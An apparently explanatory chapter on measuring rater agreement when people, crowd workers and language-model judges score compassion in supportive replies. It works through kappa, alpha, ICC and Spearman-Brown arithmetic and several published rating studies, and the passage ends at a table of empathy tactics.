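Alpha and kappa diverge when raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose two raters agree that 40 of 100 replies are compassionate and that 20 are not, and disagree about the other 40. If each rater calls 20 of the disputed replies compassionate, kappa and alpha are both about 0.17. If rater 1 calls 35 of them compassionate and rater 2 calls only the other 5 compassionate, alpha stays at 0.17 but kappa rises to 0.24. Kappa rises even though the raters agree on as many replies as before, because the difference in their label rates lowers the agreement expected by chance in kappa's formula.

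Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw and propose alpha as the standard. Krippendorff developed alpha, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the arithmetic supports the objection. If the raters are interchangeable crowd workers, their individual habits shouldn't affect the baseline. Alpha removes that effect by pooling everyone's ratings before calculating chance disagreement.

### Strict and lenient raters

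Pooling the raters' scores can lower alpha when one rater is more lenient than another, even if they rank the replies identically. Suppose a lenient rater scores four replies 3, 4, 4 and 5 for compassion, and a strict rater scores the same replies 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their scores for each reply differ by 2, so the observed disagreement, Do, is 4. Two scores drawn at random from all eight have an average squared difference of 3.43. Interval alpha is 1 − 4/3.43, or about −0.17.

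A negative alpha can have several causes. In this example, the gap between the raters is larger than the differences between the replies. Reversed rankings can also make alpha negative. If the strict rater had given 5, 4, 4 and 3 instead, alpha would have been −0.75. Each rater's average score and the correlation between their scores would distinguish these two cases. Krippendorff also allows for sampling error as a cause of values below zero, and four replies are too few to rule it out.

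The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from real differences between the replies. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six forms, and *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten. ICC(2,1) suits numerical scores when the same raters score every reply and represent a larger population of similar raters. The "2" refers to that design, and the "1" means that the result describes a single rater's scores.

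ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

Here n is the number of replies and k is the number of raters. The three MS terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. MSR reflects how much the replies' averages differ, MSC reflects how much the raters' averages differ, and MSE reflects the remaining variation.

For the strict and lenient raters, MSR is 1.33 and MSC is 8. MSE is 0 because each reply's average and each rater's severity fully determine the ratings. ICC(2,1) is 1.33 / (1.33 + 2 × 8/4), or 0.25. Koo and Li also describe a "consistency" form that ignores constant differences between raters, which is a perfect 1 for these two raters.

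The right figure depends on how the developer will use the scores. If each rater's scores are used only to choose the better of two replies, severity cancels out and the consistency form is appropriate. Severity matters a great deal if different raters score different replies and the developer pools the results. The lenient rater gave the worst reply a 3 and the strict rater gave the best reply a 3, so a pooled dataset could record the two replies as equally compassionate.

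Koo and Li point out that the ICC can also be low because the replies being rated hardly vary. Suppose the variance due to raters and error is 0.5. If the replies' true variance is 2, the ICC is 2/2.5, or 0.80. If the replies all come from similarly warm chatbots and their true variance is only 0.5, the ICC is 0.5/1, or 0.50, even though the raters are just as careful. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and three raters. A developer comparing two panels of raters should, if possible, give them the same replies.

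### What more raters can fix

Averaging several people's scores usually gives a steadier result than relying on one person. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much steadier:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In this formula, r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters averaged. In Jafari and colleagues' study, three psychiatrists rated replies for empathy, and r was 0.204. This means that 20.4% of the variance in one psychiatrist's scores came from real differences between replies and 79.6% came from everything else. Averaging keeps the first part the same and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the three psychiatrists' average score is 0.204 / (0.204 + 0.796/3), or about 0.43.

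Reaching 0.80 would take 16 raters, since 15 would reach only 0.79. This estimate is rough because r is uncertain. Jafari and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for r runs from 0.158 to 0.252, which implies anywhere from 22 raters down to 12. Developers might be able to afford 16 crowd workers for every reply, but most could not afford 16 psychiatrists.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent and so tend to average out, but errors that raters share remain in the average. If all 16 raters give long replies higher compassion scores just for being long, the average scores for those replies will be too high as well. This may even raise the coefficient, because the calculation treats score differences caused by a shared preference for length as real differences in compassion.

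Averaging also doesn't settle a disagreement of principle. If 60% of raters give a reply 5 and 40% give it 2, the average from a large panel will be highly repeatable, at about 3.8, but it will match neither view.

A developer should report the reliability of the scores it will actually use. Koo and Li advise choosing the averaged form of the ICC only when the real procedure averages several raters. Quoting an ICC of 0.43 for a panel of three would be misleading if each training label came from one person.

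### What counts as good enough

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word such as "fair" or "substantial", with each word covering a range of values. Domenic Cicchetti's ranges are common for the ICC and Krippendorff's for alpha. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of ratings of hospital pharmacists' interventions, uses both. The burnout study used a third set, by Landis and Koch, for kappa, and Koo and Li suggest a fourth for the ICC. The table applies all four to 0.63, the value of both weighted kappa and interval alpha for the 100 replies.

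| Bands | Levels | Verdict on 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent | Good |
| Landis and Koch | 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Koo and Li | Below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.67 poor; 0.67–0.79 moderate; 0.80 and above high | Poor |

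The coefficients measure slightly different things, which justifies some of this variation. But Cicchetti's bands and Koo and Li's are both for the ICC, and an ICC of 0.76 is "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale but barely "good" on Koo and Li's. These cut-offs are conventions, and no calculation shows that labels become safe to use at 0.67 or 0.75. Koo and Li say that the ICC has no standard values for acceptable reliability, and Kumar and colleagues call the verbal grades for kappa arbitrary.

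Kumar and colleagues instead used the agreement among their experts as the benchmark for everyone else. This is more informative than a general-purpose band because it accounts for how hard the question is. But if experts barely agree on an item, the benchmark is so low that a crowd or a language model can meet it without being much use.

Deciding whether agreement is high enough should also take sampling error into account. In the newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a chance of about 1% that true reliability was below 0.70, and about 95% that it was below 0.80. A researcher could therefore use the ratings with some confidence if the required minimum was 0.70, but would have to reject them if it was 0.80.

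### Reliability is not validity

Ratings can be reliable, meaning that raters give the same answers, without being valid, meaning that the answers measure what they are supposed to measure. Suppose a guideline told raters to mark a reply compassionate exactly when it contains the word "sorry". Careful raters would reach an alpha of 1, but they would mark "I'm sorry, but it was only a dog" as compassionate. *Too good to be true* warns that very high coefficients can be a reason for suspicion, and a rule like this is one way to get them.

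Poor reliability limits validity. If errors are independent, a score's correlation with the quality it measures cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For a single rater with a reliability of 0.204, the maximum correlation is about 0.45. Raising reliability raises this maximum but doesn't ensure that the actual correlation gets closer to it.

An experiment with chatbot replies shows how raters on a team can come to agree more with each other while their ratings diverge from those of other teams. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) split into six pairs, each acting as a separate research group. The pairs all started from the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and scored replies from 1 to 5. After each batch of 50, each pair discussed its disagreements and agreed on rules for similar cases. The title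 compares these rules to common law, in which courts build up precedents that differ from country to country.

The target was an average linear-weighted kappa of 0.7. The two pairs of raters that reached it had rescored the same 50 replies in a new order after each discussion, until they agreed well enough to move on. The other four pairs scored different replies each time, and none reached the target. Some of the successful pairs' agreement may have come from remembering the discussion, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that repetition makes the ratings less independent.

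Raters within each of those two pairs agreed with each other more than they agreed with the other pair. On information content, one pair scored how specific a reply was, while the other scored its length and factual accuracy. The remaining pairs disagreed about humanlikeness. Two of them judged the reply without considering the conversation, so a reply that merely repeated the user's words could score highly. The other two marked the same reply down for repetition.

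Crowd workers then applied the finished guidelines to 400 replies. Lee and colleagues had chosen workers whose agreement with the researchers was above 0.7 in a trial, but agreement in the main task was much lower. For the four pairs that used fresh replies, average agreement on humanlikeness was 0.37 among workers following the same guideline and 0.22 among workers following different guidelines. The averages were closer for appropriateness, at 0.42 and 0.38, and the pairs had understood that word in much the same way from the start.

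The experiment is limited evidence about compassion because the raters who wrote the rules were all co-authors, the definitions were deliberately brief, and nobody rated warmth. But compassion seems more like humanlikeness than appropriateness in that people bring different ideas of it to the task. One team might rule that silence about the dog is neutral and another that it is insensitive. Each could train its raters to near-perfect agreement, and the two datasets would still contain conflicting ratings of the same reply.

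Checking whether ratings are valid requires comparing them with something outside the panel. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes replicability, which is agreement between independent coders, from accuracy, which is agreement with a trusted standard. Evidence of accuracy is stronger, but he notes that such standards rarely exist. For compassion, the nearest substitutes are the recipient's judgment and the ratings of a separately trained panel. Neither is authoritative, but either could reveal a rule particular to the original panel that its raters had stopped noticing.

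## Rating experiments with experts, crowds and language models

Two experiments each asked three experts to rate supportive replies and found very different levels of agreement. The communication scholars in Kumar and colleagues' 2025 study agreed fairly well on most questions, but the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed poorly on every question they were asked. The better guide for a developer deciding how far to trust compassion labels depends on what the raters read and what they had to decide.

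### Communication scholars and replies written by people

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations for each of their four schemes, 200 in all. In three of the sets, one person described a problem and another tried to help. In the fourth, the Lend an Ear pilot, people comforted an AI partner that described a problem at work. For each of the three older schemes, the researchers used existing crowd scores to choose ten conversations from the top quarter, ten from the bottom quarter and thirty from the middle, which ensured that the sample included poor replies as well as good ones.

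All three experts were authors of the paper. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They read a brief overview of the schemes and then worked alone, without the long joint training that communication researchers normally do first. Each answered 21 questions, for a total of 1,050 ratings.

Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Alpha for all three experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across the questions, with a median of 0.55. The table gives weighted kappa for eight of the questions. The last two columns compare the median of the three experts' ratings with ratings from Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and from crowd raters.

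| Question | Between experts (median pair) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
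| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed most about questions and advice, which a rater can identify in specific sentences. For "interpretations", they had to judge whether a line showed understanding or was only a claim to understand.

For interpretations, experts 2 and 3 agreed with each other at 0.62, but each agreed with expert 1 at below 0.30, so the median was 0.29. This looks more like one person following a different rule than three people guessing, and a short discussion might have fixed it. On Lend an Ear's question about showing understanding through paraphrase, all three pairs agreed at between 0.37 and 0.47, which probably calls for a better question.

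Some of the agreement is also the same judgment counted several times, because many of the questions overlap. Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap with a variance inflation factor, which shows how well an expert's answer to one question can be predicted from that expert's other answers. At a factor of 10, the other answers account for 90% of the variation. The factor exceeded 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. Agreement on those questions is closer to one finding than to several, and Perceived Empathy supplies nine of the 21 questions used to calculate the overall median.

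### How the crowd differed from the experts

Crowd raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, calculated from the figures for the individual questions (the paper's discussion section gives 0.20). Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained raters give credit for good intentions. In EPITOME's conversations, crowd raters found strong interpretations in 50% of replies, compared with 20% for the experts. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought the same reply validated emotions or showed understanding, but no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

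In one EPITOME exchange, a supporter asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts scored this as a weak exploration because it was superficial and left the support to someone else. The crowd rater scored it as strong simply because the supporter had asked a question.

Training crowd raters and averaging their ratings didn't bring them to expert-level agreement. EPITOME's crowd raters had up to an hour of training but reached only 0.51 agreement with the experts on explorations, where the experts reached 0.76 with each other. The Lend an Ear conversations had a median of three crowd ratings each, and the crowd's average matched the experts less well than the experts matched one another. As the previous section explained, averaging can't remove an error that raters share, and rating too generously seems to be such an error.

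The exception is EPITOME's emotional-reactions item, the question closest to compassion. On this item, the crowd rater's agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than Gemini's and higher than the experts' median agreement with each other. This result comes from one question and 50 conversations, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample. But it suggests that a trained crowd rater can recognise an expression of concern, even if the same person is a poor judge of the writer's understanding.

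The experts were reliable but not good at predicting how recipients felt. On the six Perceived Empathy questions that recipients also answered, the crowd's agreement with recipients was 0.33, while the experts' was only 0.11. The experts' labels are the better choice for a developer who wants replies that meet a professional standard, but there is little reason to prefer them for finding out whether users feel understood.

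### Psychiatrists and replies written by AI

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them, producing 360 replies. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

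| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
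| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

On empathy and validation, rater A's average was 1.244 points above rater C's, a difference of more than one level on the rubric. A reply earns a 3 if it shows warmth and acknowledges emotions at least once, and a 4 if it contains several validating statements and offers reassurance. If a developer set a pass mark of 4 for compassion, many replies would pass or fail depending on which psychiatrist rated them.

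The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores deviated from the panel's average by about 0.60 points, and least over replies about ADHD (0.46 points). They disagreed more about the empathy of Grok-4's replies than about that of the other models' replies (0.68 points against 0.50), so a reliability figure measured on one chatbot's replies may not apply to another's.

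In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A put safety first and checked whether each reply could hurt someone. Rater A generally passed harmless replies, even if they offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about whether the user would stay in the conversation and seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure because the user might close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed culture and context, and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits because it cannot determine how isolated its user is or whom they might consult.

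### Principle or error?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the low coefficients reflect disagreement on principle among the psychiatrists, not measurement error. If so, more training would not help, and averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds. The published figures allow a partial test of this conclusion.

The evidence is best for boundaries and disclaimers. Rater C reported giving a high grade only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and rater C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both rules are reasonable, and each fits the scores its rater gave.

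But the rubric may have caused much of this disagreement. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly states its role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither definition. Rater C seems to have scored such replies by the missing disclaimer, and rater A by the referral. If the researchers had asked about disclaimers and referrals separately, the two psychiatrists might have agreed on whether each was present while disagreeing about which mattered more.

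The empathy factor has the same weakness. It combines warmth with open-mindedness and the absence of judgment, and a score of 2 covers both polite but impersonal replies and those with a "moralizing undertone". A warm, slightly preachy reply therefore fits both a 2 for its preaching and a 3 or 4 for its warmth.

Some of the statistical evidence for principled disagreement is also weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues report that rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that rater A gave a 4 for boundaries. But rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so the figure would have been about 92% even if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

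They also interpret the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative because some raters score more harshly than others. The ICC for boundaries suggests this explanation, since it was positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.123. Its formula can only give a positive value if the raters tend, at least slightly, to rank the replies in the same order.

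The harm scores are harder to reconcile with the interviews. Jafari and colleagues treat rater C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm as a sign that rater C saw more danger in the replies, consistent with rater C's strict scores elsewhere. But in the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, so on that scale rater C saw the least danger of the three raters. Either the researchers or rater C misread the direction of the scale. If rater C did, the scores for two of the eight factors contain an ordinary error.

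Readers cannot tell from the published figures how far the psychiatrists agreed about which replies were more empathic, because the ICC(2,1) also counts differences in how strictly they scored as disagreement. Removing those differences would raise the empathy coefficient, by an amount that depends on how widely each psychiatrist's scores varied. It would rise from 0.204 to about 0.28 if each psychiatrist's scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, and to about 0.52 if the standard deviation were half a point. A coefficient of 0.28 would still indicate serious disagreement about the replies themselves. If it were 0.52, much of the disagreement would have come from one strict rater and one lenient one, which a developer could correct by subtracting each rater's average.

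The interviews show that the psychiatrists had reasons for their scores, but people can give a coherent account of scores they assigned partly by habit or mood. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once. If they had scored some replies again a month later, the researchers could have compared each rater's consistency over time with the agreement between raters. This would have helped distinguish raters whose stable standards differ from their colleagues' from raters who make errors and can't repeat their own scores. For now, principled disagreement is a good explanation of the boundaries scores but only a possible explanation of the empathy scores.

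### Why the two panels got such different results

The choice of coefficient explains little of the difference in agreement. Both groups of researchers also reported alpha, and the highest value for the psychiatrists (0.209) is below the lowest for the communication scholars (0.29).

A more likely cause is the range of quality in the replies. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included poor conversations, and their supporters were ordinary people, some of whom changed the subject or dismissed the problem. Four recent language models answering mental-health questions would probably produce much more uniform replies, and reliability coefficients fall when the items hardly differ. Jafari and colleagues could check this with their existing data by measuring how much the replies' average scores varied. But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't make one psychiatrist's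 average empathy rating 1.244 points higher than another's.

Whether a person or a language model wrote a reply may itself matter. Language models tend to write fluent, predictable condolences, and raters have to decide whether these deserve full marks. Neither experiment can test whether authorship matters, because people wrote all the replies in the first (the researchers removed the AI-written replies from the Perceived Empathy set) and models wrote all the replies in the second. A test would need one panel to rate both kinds without knowing which was which.

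The wording of the questions clearly affected agreement in the first experiment, since the same experts reading the same EPITOME replies reached 0.76 on one question and 0.29 on another. It had some effect in the second too. Active listening, which the rubric defines partly by paraphrases and clarifying questions, had the highest ICC of the eight factors. The factor that covered disclaimers had the lowest, even though disclaimers are just as visible as questions, so a visible feature helps raters agree only if they know what score it should produce.

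The more serious subject matter in the second experiment also seems to have played only a limited part in the disagreement. A clumsy reply about suicide has greater consequences than one about a difficult boss, and psychiatrists may reasonably tolerate different amounts of risk. But even for ADHD, where the psychiatrists agreed most, the average deviation was more than three-quarters of what it was for suicidal thoughts.

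The three communication scholars were co-authors, and one had trained with another, so they may have shared assumptions about empathic communication. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treated. With only three raters, one unusual rater can greatly change the agreement coefficients, as expert 1 did for interpretations and rater C did for boundaries. Either team could recalculate its coefficients with each rater left out in turn, which would show how much the results depended on one person, but not how common that person's view is in the profession.

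### Attempts to raise agreement

Letting raters talk to each other should help if they disagree because they understand a definition differently. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Annotator in the Loop*, with seven US-based raters and 11,973 comments from news websites. The raters marked each comment for compassion, curiosity, respect and three other qualities. The study defined compassion as identifying with other people's feelings or showing concern or support for them.

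The raters worked part-time for ten weeks. They began with three 90-minute group sessions, in which they rated examples, argued about them and helped rewrite the definitions. The researchers then stopped changing the definitions, but each group kept meeting weekly with a researcher to discuss difficult comments. The raters were still finding new problems weeks into the work. Some took compassion to mean seeing another person's point of view, and others took it to mean sharing a feeling.

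Alpha for empathy (the paper's name for the compassion label in its results) was 0.442, compared with 0.217 in an earlier dataset of similar size whose crowd raters followed a template without discussion. Alpha for curiosity rose far more, from 0.193 to 0.625, probably because raters can spot a follow-up question more easily than concern.

Discussion may not be the only reason agreement was higher. The earlier dataset had different raters. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues also used a program to select comments likely to show the qualities they wanted, which can raise alpha by making a rare label more common. They interviewed their raters and chose people who could explain their reasoning. None of the raters who answered a survey placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, so they may have agreed about compassion in political comments partly because they shared an outlook.

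The pilot studies give some idea of how much refining the definitions can improve agreement by itself. In the first, crowd workers on Prolific rated a set of posts, and alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities. The researchers then refined the definitions and ran a second pilot, with no discussion among the workers. Alpha rose for almost every quality, to a range of 0.12 to 0.43. The two pilots used different workers, so some of the rise could be luck, but rewriting a definition takes much less time than ten weeks of meetings.

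Longer training can improve agreement between raters when the scheme is narrow. Kumar and colleagues cite work on verbal person-centredness, a scheme for judging how far a comforting message acknowledges the other person's feelings. Trained raters using it reached an alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations, and Kumar and colleagues therefore regard their own experts' figures as a lower bound. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped their psychiatrists, since agreement would require someone to give up a clinical philosophy. Their ninety minutes of calibration is a weak test of that belief, because the raters of news comments spent three times as long in group sessions before they started and then met every week.

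More agreement is not always better, though. The experiment by Lee and colleagues showed that a team that talks long enough can settle on rules no other team would choose. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't measure the quality of the labels. A developer who brings raters together should keep both their first, independent scores and their later ones, so that legitimate objections stay on record when raters change their minds.

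Early work on training chatbots from human preferences rarely recorded such details. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found most major RLHF papers left agreement statistics out of their methods sections. They add that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes how the company screened its contractors but not how long it spent calibrating them. Those contractors compared whole replies for general quality, so even a high agreement rate would be weak evidence that they agreed on compassion.

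### Language models as judges

A language model can rate responses cheaply and without fatigue, and its ratings agreed with the communication scholars' about as well as the scholars agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a guide to empathic communication, three scored examples and the same questions the experts had answered. The median weighted kappa was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.58 between experts. Gemini's agreement with the experts tended to be high on questions where they agreed with each other and low where they didn't.

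Comparing 0.60 with 0.58 makes the model look slightly better than it was, because the researchers compared each expert with one other expert but compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy. If one expert's reliability is 0.58, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.81 for a panel of three, and a fourth expert of the same quality should correlate with the panel at about √(0.58 × 0.81), or 0.68. This estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation and the median as an average. It suggests that Gemini was somewhat worse than another expert would have been, though still much better than the crowd on most questions.

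Results also depend on the model and the prompt. In a supplementary comparison that used scored examples, median agreement with the experts was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones may do better, but a developer would have to check their ratings against people's.

Agreement among models can't replace that check. The three models agreed with each other fairly well on every question, with alpha between 0.51 and 0.75. But on whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, their agreement with the experts in the supplementary comparison was 0.12, 0.11 and 0.14, while the experts' median agreement with each other was 0.49. The models had evidently learned similar ideas of what dismissal looks like, which differed from the experts' ideas. A developer who took the models' agreement as confirmation would be most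 misled about dismissive replies, which are the ones most likely to hurt someone.

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on a much larger scale. Their first dataset, MentalBench-100k, contains 10,000 one-turn counselling exchanges, each with the original reply and nine from language models. For the second, MentalAlign-70k, three experts with psychiatric training rated all ten replies from 1,000 of these exchanges on seven qualities, which makes 70,000 ratings. Four language models then rated the same replies.

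Every judge scored empathy too generously, averaging between 0.58 and 0.82 points higher than the experts on the five-point scale. The judges' agreement with the experts on empathy was therefore only 0.29 to 0.50 on the form of the ICC that counts differences in severity, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 on the consistency form, which ignores them. Badawi and colleagues propose correcting a constant error of this kind by calibration, which would mean subtracting it.

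But these coefficients describe how well a judge ranks chatbots, and developers often need to label single replies. Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC, so random mistakes about individual replies mostly cancelled out. This left only nine averages per judge, and the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy ratings runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

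The paper's error figures give a better idea of how accurately a model rates a single reply. GPT-4o's mean squared error for empathy was 1.391, and it overrated replies by 0.817 points on average. Subtracting the square of the overrating leaves about 0.72, so even with the average overrating corrected, GPT-4o would typically miss the experts' score by about 0.85 points. The same calculation gives about 0.9 points for the other three judges. Since most scores fall between 3 and 5, that is a large error for a training label, though it may be tolerable when averaging a thousand ratings to compare two chatbots.

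The judges seemed much less reliable on safety, with consistency between 0.26 and 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the necessary expertise. Another possible cause is that the experts gave all nine chatbots similar average scores for safety, from 4.46 to 4.96, so there was little difference for the judges to detect. The experts' averages for guidance varied more, from 3.07 to 4.51, and the judges' consistency there was at least 0.85. The judges may well be poor at recognising unsafe replies, but the set contains too few unsafe replies to test this.

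Developers sometimes score a model judge with F1, which combines its missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. If the ratings are on a scale, they must first choose a cut-off that turns them into yes or no. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings with the crowd's on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, and the F1 score ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off. Anyone who reports an F1 score for a judge of tone should give the cut-off and explain the choice.

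Researchers have also replaced some people's ratings of their own feelings with a language model's estimates. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used essays by people who had read news stories about harm and rated how sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and soft-hearted they felt, from 1 to 7. A language model estimated the same six scores from each essay. Where the model's average differed from the writer's by more than a chosen threshold, the researchers treated the writer's answer as noise and used the model's instead.

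Suppose someone reports a 6 after reading about a flood but writes a flat summary of the damage, and the model gives the essay a 2. With a threshold of 3, the gap is large enough that the 2 replaces the 6. The writer may have clicked carelessly, as paid participants sometimes do. Or the writer may have felt a lot but expressed little of it, in which case both scores are right because they measure different things. Either case could produce the same gap, so a large gap is poor evidence that the writer's score was wrong.

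As a better check, Hasan and colleagues trained a smaller language model on the altered labels and tested it on essays whose labels they had not changed. It predicted those writers' own answers better than a model trained on the original labels, with a correlation of 0.648, so the replacements had removed some noise from the training data. But that correlation accounts for only about 42% of the variation in what people said they felt, so the result doesn't justify preferring the model's score to the writer's in any particular case.

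## Reader surveys of what counts as compassionate

Readers usually rate supportive replies by language models as more compassionate than replies by people. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites two reviews of such comparisons. In one, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies did. The size of the advantage depends on who wrote the human replies and what the readers knew about them.

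### Human and AI replies side by side

Early comparisons mostly concerned medical advice. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) instead used 15 Reddit posts about everyday troubles with parenting, relationships and work. A research assistant trained in psychology replied to each post, aiming to make the person feel better, and three language models answered the same posts. The 193 raters didn't know who had written each reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the research assistant's replies 3.41 for empathy on average, Mistral's 3.70, and GPT-4 Turbo's and Llama 2's both 4.09. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for extra empathy made no significant difference (4.14), so its ordinary replies may already have been about as empathic as it could make them.

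One person wrote all the human replies, so the models may have outdone only that person. Length may also have affected the ratings. The researchers asked for 100 to 150 words, but in a second study with the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 186 words and Llama 2 averaged 219. Mistral, the lowest-rated model, averaged 137.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues chose stronger human competitors for their four experiments, which had 556 participants in total. For the first two, ten crowd workers wrote replies, and the researchers kept those from the five whom a panel ranked as most compassionate. For the other two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies. The researchers used every reply they generated with GPT-4. In the first experiment, the AI replies scored higher, with a Cohen's d of 0.73, which is the average gap between a participant's AI and human scores divided by the standard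 deviation of those gaps. If the gaps were normally distributed, about three-quarters of the 54 participants scored the AI higher.

The table gives average empathy or compassion ratings, all on five-point scales.

| Human writers | Source | Human replies | AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant trained in psychology | Lee and colleagues | 3.41 | 3.70 to 4.09 |
| Five selected crowd workers | Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 1 | 3.50 | 4.08 |
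| Five crisis-line volunteers | Ovsyannikova and colleagues, experiment 3 | 3.47 | 4.08 |
| 27 graduates in psychology or related fields | *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* | 3.71 | 4.14 to 4.20 |

The crisis volunteers scored no better than the selected crowd workers. This is weak evidence about how well the volunteers comfort people, because each wrote a single message about an invented situation, while they normally work by telephone and can respond to what a caller says next.

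Doctors do much worse in these comparisons. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 medical questions. ChatGPT averaged 4.18 for empathy and the doctors 2.70, a gap more than twice as large as any in the table. A doctor answering a medical question is mainly trying to inform and may be in a hurry. The comparisons in the table are fairer because the human writers were also trying to comfort someone. One of the review's eight studies of empathy found no significant difference.

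### What readers reward

The ratings don't show which features of a reply readers liked. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* applied the checklist of ten empathy tactics to 290 human and 303 AI replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three raters first coded 100 replies, with an average alpha of 0.78, and one of them then coded the rest. The examples below show what each tactic might look like in a reply to the user whose dog died.

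| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry." |
| Empowerment | "You're strong enough to get through today." |
| Validation | "Anyone would find it hard to concentrate." |
| Information | "Some charities run pet-loss helplines." |
| Paraphrasing | "You've lost your dog and you still have a report due." |
| Reappraisal | "One late report won't matter in a year." |
| Self-disclosure | "I lost my dog last spring." |
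| Advice | "Ask for an extension." |
| Assistance | "Send me your notes and I'll draft it." |
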